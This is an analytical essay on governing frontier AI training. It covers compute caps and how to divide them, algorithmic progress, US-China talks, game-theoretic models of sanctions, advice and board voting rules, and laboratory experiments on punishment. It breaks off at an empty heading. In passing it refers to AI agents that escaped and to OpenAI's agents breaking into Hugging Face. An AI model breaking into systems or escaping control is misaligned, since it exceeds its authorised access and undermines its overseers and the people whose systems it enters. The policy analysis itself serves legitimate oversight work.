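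None of the three plans sets a limit on total training and divides it into shares. A cap on each training run is simpler because nobody has to negotiate a share, but developers can still carry out more runs. A developer with enough chips could train ten specialised models at once, each just under the cap. A limit on total training would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide how to divide it.

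### Dividing a ceiling among five developers

Suppose five developers together used 200 units of computing power last year, and an international body caps their total at 100. Each developer places a fixed value on every unit up to the amount it used last year, and none on any more. The body could give all five the same share or halve what each used last year. It could also hold an auction in which the highest bids win and every winner pays the highest losing bid. The dollar figures below show what each developer's share is worth to it, minus any payment.

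| Developer | Last year's use | Value per unit | Equal shares | By past use | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 units | $40m | 20 units, $800m | 40 units, $1,600m | 80 units, $800m |
| B | 60 units | $30m | 20 units, $600m | 30 units, $900m | Nothing |
| C | 30 units | $20m | 20 units, $400m | 15 units, $300m | Nothing |
| D | 20 units | $50m | 20 units, $1,000m | 10 units, $500m | 20 units, $400m |
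| E | 10 units | $10m | 20 units, $100m | 5 units, $50m | Nothing |

A and B do best when shares follow past use, while C, D and E do best with equal shares. In a majority vote, equal shares would therefore win by three to two. If decisions required consensus, either side could block the other's choice.

The auction would put the computing power where developers value it most, but it is nobody's first choice. A and D would pay $30 million a unit, the amount of B's losing bid, for a total of $3 billion. A would get four times as much computing power as under equal shares but be no better off, because the fee would offset the extra value.

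If the body returned the $3 billion in equal parts, each developer would receive $600 million. No developer would do worse than under equal shares, and A, C and E would do better. A refund would make the auction more acceptable, but it would not end the dispute, because A and B would still prefer shares based on past use.

Whether A would block a proposal depends on what happens if the talks fail. If failure meant no ceiling, A would compare its share with last year's computing power, which was worth $3.2 billion to it. It would accept equal shares only if it valued the slowdown, including the restraint on its rivals, at $2.4 billion or more. For shares based on past use, the threshold would be $1.6 billion. If all frontier training had to stop until the members agreed, A would gain from any of the three rules. It might still hold out for the rule that suited it best, but each month of delay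 would cost it money.

Companies could also manipulate each rule in a different way. If developers expected shares to be based on past use, they would train more before that use was counted. If every company got an equal share, one could split in two to claim two shares. In an auction, a rich company might buy units just to keep them from a competitor.

Under a treaty, governments would vote, partly on behalf of their own developers. If developers A and B were American and the rest Chinese, the United States would defend shares based on past use, and China would defend equal shares.

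### Why the limits count compute

The total computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice and the running time. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations if they ran at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, or about thirty times the cap in the superintelligence agreement. An inspector can count the chips and compare the developer's logs with its electricity use, so computation figures are harder to manipulate than benchmark scores.

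The supply of chips is unusually concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for frontier training, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced ones. Trager and colleagues suggest a registry of chip owners, with a unique number for each piece of hardware. The registry would be less complete for chips sold before it began.

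The main objection to a fixed cap is that the same amount of computing power keeps producing better models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of eight times as much training after two years. After about 40 months, a developer that kept to the 10²⁴ cap could match the 3 × 10²⁵ run above. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

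One reply is to lower the limit over time. To cancel out progress at the estimated rate, the body would have to cut the limit by about 65 percent a year. If each cut needed consensus, a single member could block it and let the limit erode. The treaty could instead make the cuts automatic unless the members agreed to stop them. But if progress slowed, the limit would become far stricter than anyone had intended.

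Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research itself. This deals with the cause, but a new algorithm can begin as an idea in one person's head, so it is much harder to monitor than a data centre. The restrictions could also stop useful work, including some safety research.

A third reply is that the erosion may be slower under a strict cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past gain came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, and that progress for small models had been far slower than earlier estimates implied. Researchers also need computing power to discover which ideas work. Both points support a low cap more than one near today's frontier, where developers could still use the methods that work best at scale.

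The conditional treaty avoids part of the problem by using compute only to decide which models need examining. Auditors can then judge what a model can do, however efficiently its developer trained it. But better algorithms would still let developers train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, unless members kept lowering it.

### The United States and China

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so neither government is likely to accept a limit that does not also apply to the other. Neither signed the September statement. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted that the statement did not go as far as asking for a slowdown. Senior officials from the two countries had met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety. After Trump met Xi Jinping later that week, the United States announced a channel for reporting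 AI incidents and a continuing dialogue.

An incident channel could warn one government that an agent from the other country had escaped. It doesn't let either side count the other's chips, and neither has agreed to limit training. Washington objected to a panel that can only publish reports, which suggests that it would also resist a UN body that could vote on American training runs. An agreement between the two governments would fit that position better, because each would keep a veto. They would still have to divide any total ceiling between them, and shares based on past use would favour the country that had trained the most.

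## What formal theory predicts about sanctions, advice and voting rules

If the United States and China agreed to limit training, no higher authority could punish either of them for cheating, whereas a regulator can fine a developer that breaks European law. Economists and political scientists have built formal models of both situations, in which they assume what each party wants and knows and derive how it will behave. Several of the usual assumptions fit a board of rival developers badly, and some of the predictions change when those assumptions fail.

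### When a penalty deters a breach

The basic condition comes from the economics of crime, which Gary Becker founded in 1968. Suppose that a developer gains *G* by breaking a rule, that the regulator detects the breach with probability *p*, and that it then imposes a fine *F*. On average the breach earns the developer *G* − *pF*, so it does better by complying when

*pF* > *G*.

If fines are capped at 3 percent of turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, a developer with a turnover of €40 billion can be fined at most €1.2 billion. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the expected fine is €600 million, which deters only breaches that would gain the developer less than that. With a 10 percent chance, the expected fine falls to €120 million. Doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the fine, which is useful to a regulator whose fines have a legal maximum.

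If being first with a new model were worth €10 billion, a 3 percent fine would not deter the developer even if detection were certain. At a 50 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed €20 billion, half the developer's turnover. A smaller fine is enough if the board can also take away the gain, for example by forcing the developer to withdraw the model. The developer then keeps *G* only if it escapes detection, so the condition becomes *pF* > (1 − *p*)*G*. At a 50 percent chance of detection, the 3 percent fine would then deter gains of up to €1.2 billion.

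The condition assumes that the developer knows the odds, cares only about the average result and chooses whether to commit a breach. But OpenAI's managers did not choose to let their agents break into Hugging Face. Even when a breach is unintended, the prospect of a fine can give a company a reason to spend more on preventing escapes.

### Repeated dealings and the enforcement pyramid

A developer that expects to deal with a board for years has more to lose than one fine. Suppose membership of a safety arrangement is worth €100 million a year to it, and a breach would end its membership. If the developer values each year's profit at 90 percent of the previous year's, future membership is worth €900 million today. If it values each year's profit at 50 percent of the previous year's, perhaps because it expects the race to be over soon, future membership is worth €100 million. Repeated dealings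 therefore restrain a patient developer much more than one that believes it is close to winning.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a strategy that relies on a regulator dealing repeatedly with the same companies. Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at its base, where most cases should end. Above it come warnings, civil fines, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and, at the top, its loss. The regulator starts low, moves up when a company resists and comes back down when it cooperates. It needn't know in advance which companies are honest, because it can learn this from how they respond. The threat of severe penalties also gives companies a reason to cooperate at the persuasion stage. Most AI boards lack the upper levels, while the US government went almost straight to the top when it shut down Anthropic's models in June.

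*From Firms to Computation* (2025) models escalating sanctions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Each defector receives extra punishment that grows with its own record of violations, until defecting is no longer worthwhile. But a developer can still profit from early breaches. If each breach gains it €300 million, and the expected penalty starts at zero and rises by €200 million with each earlier offence, the first two breaches are profitable and the third is not. That is tolerable for late paperwork, but publishing dangerous model weights even once can do irreversible harm, so a board would have to start with a much heavier sanction for such a breach.

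### Sanctions in a race

Models of AI races add a prize for finishing first. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two developers racing for a prize so large that profits along the way hardly matter. In every round, each developer either takes safety precautions or skips them. A developer that skips them advances *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more.

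Two careful developers share the prize. Two reckless ones also share it, and they reach it *s* times sooner if no disaster occurs. Both developers are therefore better off if both take precautions when (1 − *p*)*s* < 1, or equivalently *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But a reckless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Against an opponent equally likely to be either, a careful developer wins a quarter of the prize on average and a reckless one wins three quarters, which is three times as much. These shares don't yet include the reckless developer's greater speed or its risk of disaster. When they are included, precautions spread without help only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

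If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, the risk is high enough to keep developers careful. Between 33 and 78 percent, both developers would be better off being careful, but they race anyway. Below 33 percent, racing is better for both in the model.

Han and colleagues then let careful developers punish reckless ones by slowing them down, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them, though this also slows the punisher. Punishment reduces recklessness in the middle range even when it slows the punisher as much as the offender. If it brings both to a halt, it favours safety throughout that range. But when punishment slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses fast development below 33 percent, where speed is beneficial in the model. Rewards for careful developers don't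 have this drawback, though they usually reduce recklessness less. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards while the level of risk is unknown, and sanctions once there is good evidence that it is high.

The low-risk result depends on the model's assumption that, in a disaster, the reckless developer loses its own gains and nobody outside the race is hurt. If an AI system could help attackers shut down hospitals, a 20 percent risk would hardly be acceptable just because the extra speed compensated the developer. Counting harm to outsiders would lower the 33 percent limit and shrink the range in which punishment does damage.

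Starting carefully and then copying the rival's last move often sustains cooperation in repeated games, but it doesn't help here, because the reckless developer can win before retaliation does it much harm. *To regulate or not* (2019) introduced a simple form of regulation, in which an inspector sometimes catches a reckless developer and takes away everything it earned in that round. This doesn't change the results, because one round's earnings are tiny next to the prize. A 3 percent fine is similarly small next to a €10 billion lead, whereas a power to delay the offender affects the race itself.

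Sanctions can also apply only to developers that have promised to be careful. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models pairs of developers that may make such a promise and face punishment for breaking it. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), this arrangement greatly reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle range without over-regulating the low-risk range. Like the similar contract that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, it has the weakness that a developer can avoid the penalties by never signing.

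In later models, a disaster harms all the firms. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which takes up Amodei's call for pacing, safety research advances at a steady rate while two firms decide whether to push capabilities further ahead of it. A wider gap raises the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the firms are level, both pause if the gap is fairly small but race if it is large. This is probably because the risk rises more slowly as the gap grows, so a firm already far beyond the safe level adds little danger by taking another step. If real developers behave this way, a board would find it easier to arrange a pause early than to stop a race that is well under way.

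*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches more pessimistic conclusions. If each of two players would lose an amount *D* in a catastrophe, their combined loss would be 2*D*, so even a player that fully counts its own loss deploys too soon. When the winner takes nearly all of the prize, racing is still rational despite the danger. Verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable. For example, an inspection could reveal that a rival is about to finish, which would give the other side a reason to rush. A board might reduce that danger by limiting what each developer learns about the others.

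All of these results depend on how much the winner takes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises the existing models for concentrating on arms races and winner-takes-all prizes, and points to shared testing and profit-sharing plans that could favour cooperation. Several companies now sell frontier models, which suggests that finishing second can still be profitable. But developers act on what they believe about the prize, and one that expects AI to start improving itself may believe that the winner will take nearly everything.

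### Why advice loses information

A board that can't impose sanctions has to persuade the developer to change its behaviour. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed adviser and a decision-maker whose choice affects them both. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker can't check it. If their interests differ, the adviser reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The more their interests differ, the fewer ranges the adviser can credibly distinguish.

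Wolitzky (2024) teaches a simple version in *Lecture 4* at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppose an AI model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A developer wants safeguards that match the danger exactly, while the board that tested the model wants them 0.1 stricter. If the developer believed every score, the board would report 0.4 when it had found 0.3. The developer would learn to discount the scores, and an exact figure would no longer be credible.

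The board can still credibly tell the developer whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The developer then sets the safeguards at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 if the danger is below 0.3 and 0.65 if it is above. A board that had found exactly 0.3 would want 0.4, which is equally far from both settings, so it would have no reason to mislead. If the safeguard levels that the board and the developer want differ by 0.05, the board can credibly distinguish three ranges of danger, and if they differ by 0.01, seven. Once the difference reaches 0.25, the developer can learn nothing from what the board says, however good the board's tests were.

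Developers and their advisory boards often disagree widely, as Axon and its ethics board did over armed drones. The theory suggests that Axon could easily have dismissed the board's warning as what such a board would say anyway. The theory also applies when a developer reports to a board, since the developer has a reason to understate the danger.

Even a strongly biased adviser can sometimes be useful by comparing two things. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who wants the customer to buy one but doesn't care which. The customer can't trust praise for both, but can believe the seller about which is better, since the seller gains nothing by lying about that. The chance of a sale then rises from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a board that always wants more safeguards could credibly tell a developer that the cyber risk is worse than the biological one, if it cared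 equally about both.

A second informed adviser can help even more. The decision-maker can threaten to respond to conflicting reports with an action both advisers dislike, so neither gains by lying while the other tells the truth. Wolitzky writes that it is "not necessarily" realistic to assume such an action exists. An AI board might hold back a model and replace the evaluator whenever the evaluator and the developer disagreed about the facts. But this would also punish an honest evaluator who contradicted a dishonest developer, which would encourage them to agree on a story beforehand.

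Evidence that the listener can check is a better remedy. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts unverifiable advice with disclosure in which a party can withhold information but can't falsify it. Under this kind of disclosure, a developer with excellent test results will publish them, so the board can assume that a developer that publishes nothing has worse results. The inference fails if the board doesn't know that the developer ran the test. Embedded evaluators would know whether it did, so inspection is valuable even to a board that can only advise.

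### Formal and real authority

A board may have the right to decide and still leave most decisions to the company. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior can overrule a subordinate's proposal, but does so only if she has learned enough to identify a better choice. Otherwise she approves it, because her interests and the subordinate's overlap enough to make the proposal better than guessing or doing nothing.

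Suppose a board learns enough to judge a model for itself in 20 percent of cases, and the company does in 90 percent. The board's own judgement settles 20 percent of cases. In 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), the board is uninformed and approves what the company proposes. In the remaining 8 percent, neither side knows enough to act. The company therefore has most of the real authority, even though the board has all the formal authority. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which gets much of its information from management, could be in this position even if nobody has weakened its mandate.

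According to Aghion and Tirole, a subordinate gains real authority when, among other things, the superior is overloaded, the decision is urgent, or several superiors must agree unanimously before they intervene. A part-time AI board that reviews a new model every few weeks and needs consensus to stop one would meet all three conditions.

Giving the board more information does not always help, because it also changes what the company does. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, and may tell the superior less if their aims conflict sharply. An AI company might likewise avoid tests whose results could lead to a stop. The board could counter this by requiring certain tests.

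The prediction that a board will rubber-stamp decisions depends on overlapping interests, and it weakens when a mistake could be catastrophic. An uninformed board that fears a disaster would do better to refuse than to approve, and it is more likely to refuse if the model stays on hold by default.

### Nine members who are each right four times in five

Suppose each of nine board members has a 0.8 probability of correctly judging whether a model is dangerous. They judge independently and vote according to their judgments. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is the number of ways to choose *k* members from nine, multiplied by 0.8 to the power *k* and 0.2 to the power 9 − *k*. Adding up these probabilities for the relevant values of *k* gives the results below.

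| Votes required | Chance of stopping a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Five of nine to stop | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Six of nine to stop | 0.91 | 0.003 |
| All nine to stop | 0.13 | Less than one in a million |
| All nine to release | Almost 1 | 0.87 |

A simple majority does much better than any one member because the members' errors tend to cancel out. Requiring everyone to agree loses that advantage, since a single mistake decides the result. If five models in a hundred were dangerous, a board that needed all nine votes to stop a model would let about four of the five through. If it instead needed all nine votes to release a model, it would catch all five but also block about 82 of the 95 safe models. Blocking so many safe models might be acceptable if a dangerous model could kill thousands of people, but developers would be unlikely to tolerate it for long.

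Nine board members who all read the same company briefing are unlikely to judge independently. Suppose that half the time they all rely on one shared test, which is right with probability 0.8, and otherwise judge independently with the same accuracy. A majority then stops a dangerous model with probability 0.89 instead of 0.98. If stopping the model requires all nine votes, the probability rises to 0.47, because members who share evidence agree more often. If they always relied on the same test, every voting rule would give 0.8 and the board would be no better than one member. Giving members separate sources of evidence may therefore matter more than adding seats.

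Unanimity can also be a warning that a board has been captured. *When Consensus Acquits* examines courts that may have been captured, and finds that an honest court and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when the verdict is unanimous. It cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Suppose that the board in the example has a 10 percent chance of being wholly controlled by a developer, in which case it would clear every model. Nine honest members would all clear a safe model only 13 percent of the time, so a unanimous clearance raises the chance of capture to at least 45 percent. This calculation again assumes that members judge independently. Honest members who discussed the evidence beforehand would agree much more often.

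### When members vote strategically

Even honest people may vote against their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. If she assumes they did, their votes are strong evidence of guilt, and she may vote guilty even when her own evidence suggests innocence. If many jurors reason this way, a unanimity rule can make it common both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, and a larger jury may convict innocent people more often.

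The same reasoning applies to the nine-member board when all must agree to stop. Each member's evidence is four times as likely to be right as wrong. A member whose evidence suggests that the model is safe knows that her vote matters only if the other eight vote to stop. Suppose that safe and dangerous models are equally common and that the other eight vote according to their own evidence. If all eight voted to stop, the odds that the model is dangerous would be 4⁷ to one, or more than 16,000 to one, even after counting her evidence, so she would vote to stop too.

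But once the others reason in the same way, she learns less from their votes. If the members consider both errors equally bad, in equilibrium a member with reassuring evidence votes to stop about 75 percent of the time. The board then stops 63 percent of dangerous models, up from 13 percent under honest voting, but it also stops 13 percent of safe ones. A majority rule is still much better on both counts and gives these members no reason to vote against their evidence.

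The result is more worrying when all nine members must agree to release a model. By the same argument, a member with alarming evidence now has reason to vote for release, because her vote matters only if her eight colleagues think the model is safe. The board would block 37 percent of safe models instead of 87 percent, but it would release 13 percent of dangerous ones instead of almost none.

Coughlan (2014), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replies that jurors can still vote honestly if they communicate before voting or if a split jury leads to a mistrial and a new jury. A board could copy both conditions by pooling its evidence before voting and ordering more tests when it can't agree. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found some of the predicted strategic voting in laboratory groups, but the groups' collective decisions differed from the theory's predictions.

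Discussion works best among people who want the same result, but rival developers want different ones. A delegate may understate the danger of her own company's model and exaggerate the danger of a competitor's. The discussion then becomes the kind of biased advice that Crawford and Sobel described.

The effect of biased members on the nine-member board depends heavily on the voting rule. If one member always votes for release and the other eight vote honestly, a majority still stops a dangerous model with probability 0.94. With three such members, the probability falls to 0.66. If all nine must agree, one biased member can block every stop or every release. Barring the developer under review from voting would remove the most obvious bias, but its competitors could still vote.

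### Why members without an enforcer may need unanimity

The case against unanimity so far rests on voting models that assume members obey the result. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, study organizations that cannot force members to obey. In their model, a joint action works only if every member takes part. Some members gain from it and others lose, and nobody knows before an issue arises whether they will gain or lose. If anyone defects from a decision, cooperation ends for good.

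In a simple example, nine developers vote on whether to pause training whenever a warning appears. A pause is worth €100 million to each developer and costs each one either €50 million or €180 million, with equal probability each time. With six supporters, the supporters gain €300 million in total and the three opponents lose €240 million, so a pause is worthwhile. With five supporters it isn't. The best rule, if somebody could enforce it, would therefore require six votes.

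Without an enforcer, each outvoted developer saves €80 million by carrying on but risks losing the value of future decisions. The six-vote rule produces a pause about one time in four and is worth an average of €3.3 million per decision to each developer. Suppose the board decides once a year and each developer values a year's profit at 90 percent of the previous year's. Future decisions are then worth about €30 million in total to each developer. Because this is less than the €80 million it saves by carrying on, an outvoted developer will defect, and its rivals know that it will.

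Requiring seven or eight votes doesn't help, because anyone outvoted still saves €80 million by disobeying, while the value of future cooperation falls. Only unanimity removes the temptation to disobey, since the board never asks anyone to act against their own interest. Maggi and Morelli prove that, in their model, members should generally use the voting rule that would be best with enforcement if they can sustain it, and unanimity if they can't. But unanimity would rarely produce a pause. If each developer were equally likely to favour or oppose one, all nine would agree only once in 512 votes on average, and the average gain would shrink to about €0.1 million per decision.

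The model also identifies conditions under which a majority rule can survive:

- The board decides often. If the nine developers met four times a year, with the same stakes each time, future decisions would be worth about €124 million, enough to keep an outvoted developer in line.
- Members' interests are similar. This makes a majority rule easier to sustain because future cooperation is worth more to everyone.
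- The stakes are low. A board might decide technical standards by majority and reserve unanimity for stopping a model.
- Winners can compensate losers, though very impatient members will break promises to pay as well.

An outside penalty can also keep an outvoted member in compliance. As in the deterrence condition, the fine is multiplied by the chance of being caught. For the nine developers that meet once a year, the incentive to comply is about €50 million too small to keep an outvoted member from defecting. A regulator that fined defectors a little over €100 million, with a 50 percent chance of catching them, would make up the difference. The penalty can therefore allow a board to use a majority rule and pause far more often, even if the regulator never collects a fine.

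Some of the assumptions fit rival developers poorly. Developers have a good idea which side of a vote they will be on, since the leader usually loses most from a pause. A company that expected to be outvoted repeatedly would gain little from future cooperation, so it would insist on a veto or stay away. The model also assumes that everyone can see a defection, but a secret training run could go unnoticed, which would weaken the threat unless inspectors had access to the chips.

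Maggi and Morelli extend the model to actions that a smaller "coalition of the willing" can carry out alone, assuming that those who stay out receive no benefit. But a developer that stayed out of a pause would share in the extra safety and could also take its rivals' customers. Maggi and Morelli also suggest that expelling a defector is a more credible punishment than ending all cooperation, because the remaining members lose less. A member expelled from a trade bloc loses a valuable market, but a developer expelled from a pacing agreement would be free of the limit it had wanted to escape, unless membership also brought something it needed, such as access to chips.

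## What controlled experiments show about punishment, trust and unanimity

The models in the previous section mostly assume that people cooperate or punish only when they gain by it. Economists and psychologists have tested this assumption in games that volunteers play for real money under rules the experimenters choose. Many volunteers punish cheats at their own expense, and some comply even when the penalty is smaller than what they would gain by cheating. Some also punish people who have cooperated fully, which is a risk for any board made up of competitors.

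### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use the public goods game. In a common version, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a shared project, keeping the rest. The experimenter pays every player 0.4 tokens for each token in the project, whoever contributed it. A contributed token therefore earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the contributor.

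Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The project holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24. The three contributors finish with 24 tokens each, while the free rider finishes with 44 because she kept her 20. All four would have finished with 32 if everyone had contributed, and with 20 if nobody had. Each player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, yet they are all better off when everyone contributes than when nobody does. AI developers face a similar problem if each would gain by cutting safety work but all would suffer from the resulting disaster.

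In some versions, the players see one another's contributions and can then pay to punish. Typically, each token spent on punishment takes three from the target. Free riding gained the fourth player 12 tokens, so the others must spend more than four tokens in total to make it unprofitable. If each spends two, she loses 18 and finishes with 26, and they each finish with 22.

That satisfies the deterrence condition, but the punishers have paid for it. Selfish players would not punish in the last round, because they have no later round in which to benefit from the free rider's better behaviour. If everyone foresees this, the threat also fails in the round before, and so on back to the start. Standard theory therefore predicts that selfish players who know when the game ends will never punish or contribute.

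### People pay to punish

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested this prediction on 112 students. Each student played anonymously in groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed with the same group. The experimenters reshuffled the others every round, so those students had almost no chance of meeting the same three people again. Each punishment point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. A punisher paid one token to assign a single point and 30 tokens to assign ten.

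Punishment raised the average contribution from 3.7 to 11.5 tokens out of 20 in the reshuffled groups, and from 7.5 to 17.0 in the fixed ones. The difference was widest at the end. Among the students in fixed groups, 53 percent contributed nothing in the last round without punishment, and 82.5 percent contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with it.

Contributions jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced punishment, before anyone had used it. An oversight board's power to impose penalties could likewise change developers' behaviour before the board penalises anyone. But the students evidently expected others to punish, and a board that has never used its powers may find it harder to convince a developer that it will use them.

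Fehr and Gächter attribute much of the punishment to anger at free riders. That anger explains why students paid to punish people they would never meet again, but it is a weak basis for predicting how companies will act. An executive angry at a reckless rival still has to explain to her investors the cost of punishing it.

### Moving to groups that can punish

Developers can refuse to join a board, so it also matters whether people will choose a group that can sanction them. In an experiment published in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 participants choose between a group with sanctions and one without before each of 30 rounds. Members of the first group could pay to punish free riders or reward contributors.

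At first only 37 percent of participants chose the group with sanctions, and they earned less than the others, 39 tokens against 44. By the last round 93 percent had chosen it, and they earned more, 51 tokens against 42. They also contributed 19 of their 20 tokens to the project, while the few in the other group contributed about three.

These results came from only seven sets of 12 people in one laboratory. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European cities (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). Results from five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance for a successful replication. In Oxford only 64 percent of participants ended up choosing sanctions, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the advantage in earnings was too small to rule out chance.

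In all seven cities, the students who chose sanctions earned less in the first round, and in Valencia they did not earn more than the others until after the tenth. A developer that joined a board and judged it by its first year might therefore leave too soon. The students could also make up their early losses later, but AI developers might not recover from a serious accident during the board's first months.

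People in the experiment had another reason to join, which an AI board might not give developers. Each group shared the proceeds of its project only among its members, so anyone who avoided sanctions also lost the benefits of cooperation. A developer outside a pacing agreement would still benefit from the extra safety, so the results support a board more strongly if it offers members something outsiders can't have.

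Most participants left enforcement to others. In the group with sanctions, only 16 to 30 percent of high contributors punished low contributors, depending on the city. A board that relied on developers to report one another might similarly depend on the few willing to antagonize the others.

### Punishing the wrong people

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game under the same rules with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Punishment at least tended to raise contributions in 11 cities but made no reliable difference in the other five. Average contributions in six of the cities show how widely results varied.

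| City | Without punishment (tokens out of 20) | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in every city punished free riders to a fairly similar extent, but they differed in how often they punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. This was rare in Boston, but students in Muscat and Athens punished generous players about as heavily as free riders. Average contributions were lower in cities with more antisocial punishment, with a correlation of −0.90.

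Revenge explains part of this. Across the whole experiment, students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round punished cooperators more in the next. The experimenters never told students who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely suspects. On an AI board, it would often be obvious who was responsible. A developer that had to delay a release because of a rival's complaint could file one against the rival's next model.

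Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and where the rule of law was weaker. That is a correlation among 16 groups of students, so it can't show that weak courts cause revenge. If they do, an international board would be especially vulnerable to revenge among its members, because they would have no common court to settle their disputes.

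One remedy for antisocial punishment is to have judges, rather than the players, decide the sanctions. Fehr reports in a later working paper that antisocial punishment almost disappeared under this arrangement. This favours a board on which rival developers can present evidence but independent members decide the penalty.

### Penalties that people have voted for

Developers may also obey a rule more readily if they have agreed to the penalty for breaking it. In *Why People Obey the Law*, Tyran and Feld (2002) put 102 students in groups of three and gave them 20 points each. Each contributed point returned half a point to its contributor, so a student who contributed nothing saved 10 points. A rule required everyone to contribute everything. The mild penalty for breaking it was 4 points, too little to deter a selfish player, and the severe penalty was 14.

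The experimenters imposed the rules on 42 of the students. The other 60 voted on each penalty, which applied if at least two of their group's three members supported it. The figures below are average contributions as a share of the maximum.

| | No penalty | Mild penalty | Severe penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters imposed the rule | 30% | 38% | 93% |
| Group voted on the rule | 22% after rejecting the mild penalty, 15% after rejecting the severe one | 64% | 96% |

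The severe penalty raised contributions whether or not students had chosen it. The mild penalty made little difference when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions were much higher when a group voted for it. Cooperative people voting for the mild penalty can't alone explain this, because in groups that adopted it, students who had voted against it contributed slightly more than those who had voted for it.

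The vote seems to have worked by changing what students expected of one another. Students expected the other two to contribute about a quarter of their points when neither supported the mild penalty, and about 95 percent when both did. Those who expected more also contributed more. The evidence that voting helped is modest, because each student faced each situation only once and the difference between the chosen and imposed mild penalties was barely statistically significant.

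California's $1 million maximum penalty is mild in this sense, and developers did not vote for it. A contract that developers signed voluntarily might achieve more with an equally small penalty. Signing the White House Accord, which has no penalties, is weaker evidence of a developer's intentions than a vote in this experiment.

A mild law can also weaken other kinds of enforcement. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) found that legal penalties partly replaced the players' own efforts to enforce the rules. Even so, more people complied and enforcement cost less, so the groups were better off.

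### Agreeing to create a body that can punish

In Tyran and Feld's experiment a majority could bind the third member, but a country or company can usually refuse to join a new oversight body. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) studied voluntary membership. Players first chose whether to take part in a sanctioning institution, which then took effect only if all the participants agreed. It could penalise only its own members, but players who stayed out also benefited from the members' contributions.

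Under standard theory, an institution that covers only some of the players can still be worth creating, because its members gain more from cooperating than they lose to the free riders outside. The players created institutions that raised contributions and earnings. But they were often unwilling to create one when somebody stayed out, even though they would have earned more with it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might similarly hesitate to slow down without Meta, even if slowing down together would leave each of the three better off.

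Replacing unanimity with a rule that needs less agreement does not necessarily raise contributions. *Public-Goods Games with Endogenous Institution-Formation* compared unanimity with a plurality rule. Under the plurality rule, players started fewer institutions but put a larger share of them into effect, so contributions and efficiency were about the same under both rules. Players may have been more willing to start an institution under unanimity because they knew they could still veto it.

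In the same experiment, institutions that covered more of the players were more likely to take effect, but large groups rarely managed to include everyone. Including everyone would be much harder in a treaty among all the world's governments than in an agreement among five developers.

### Sanctions and trust

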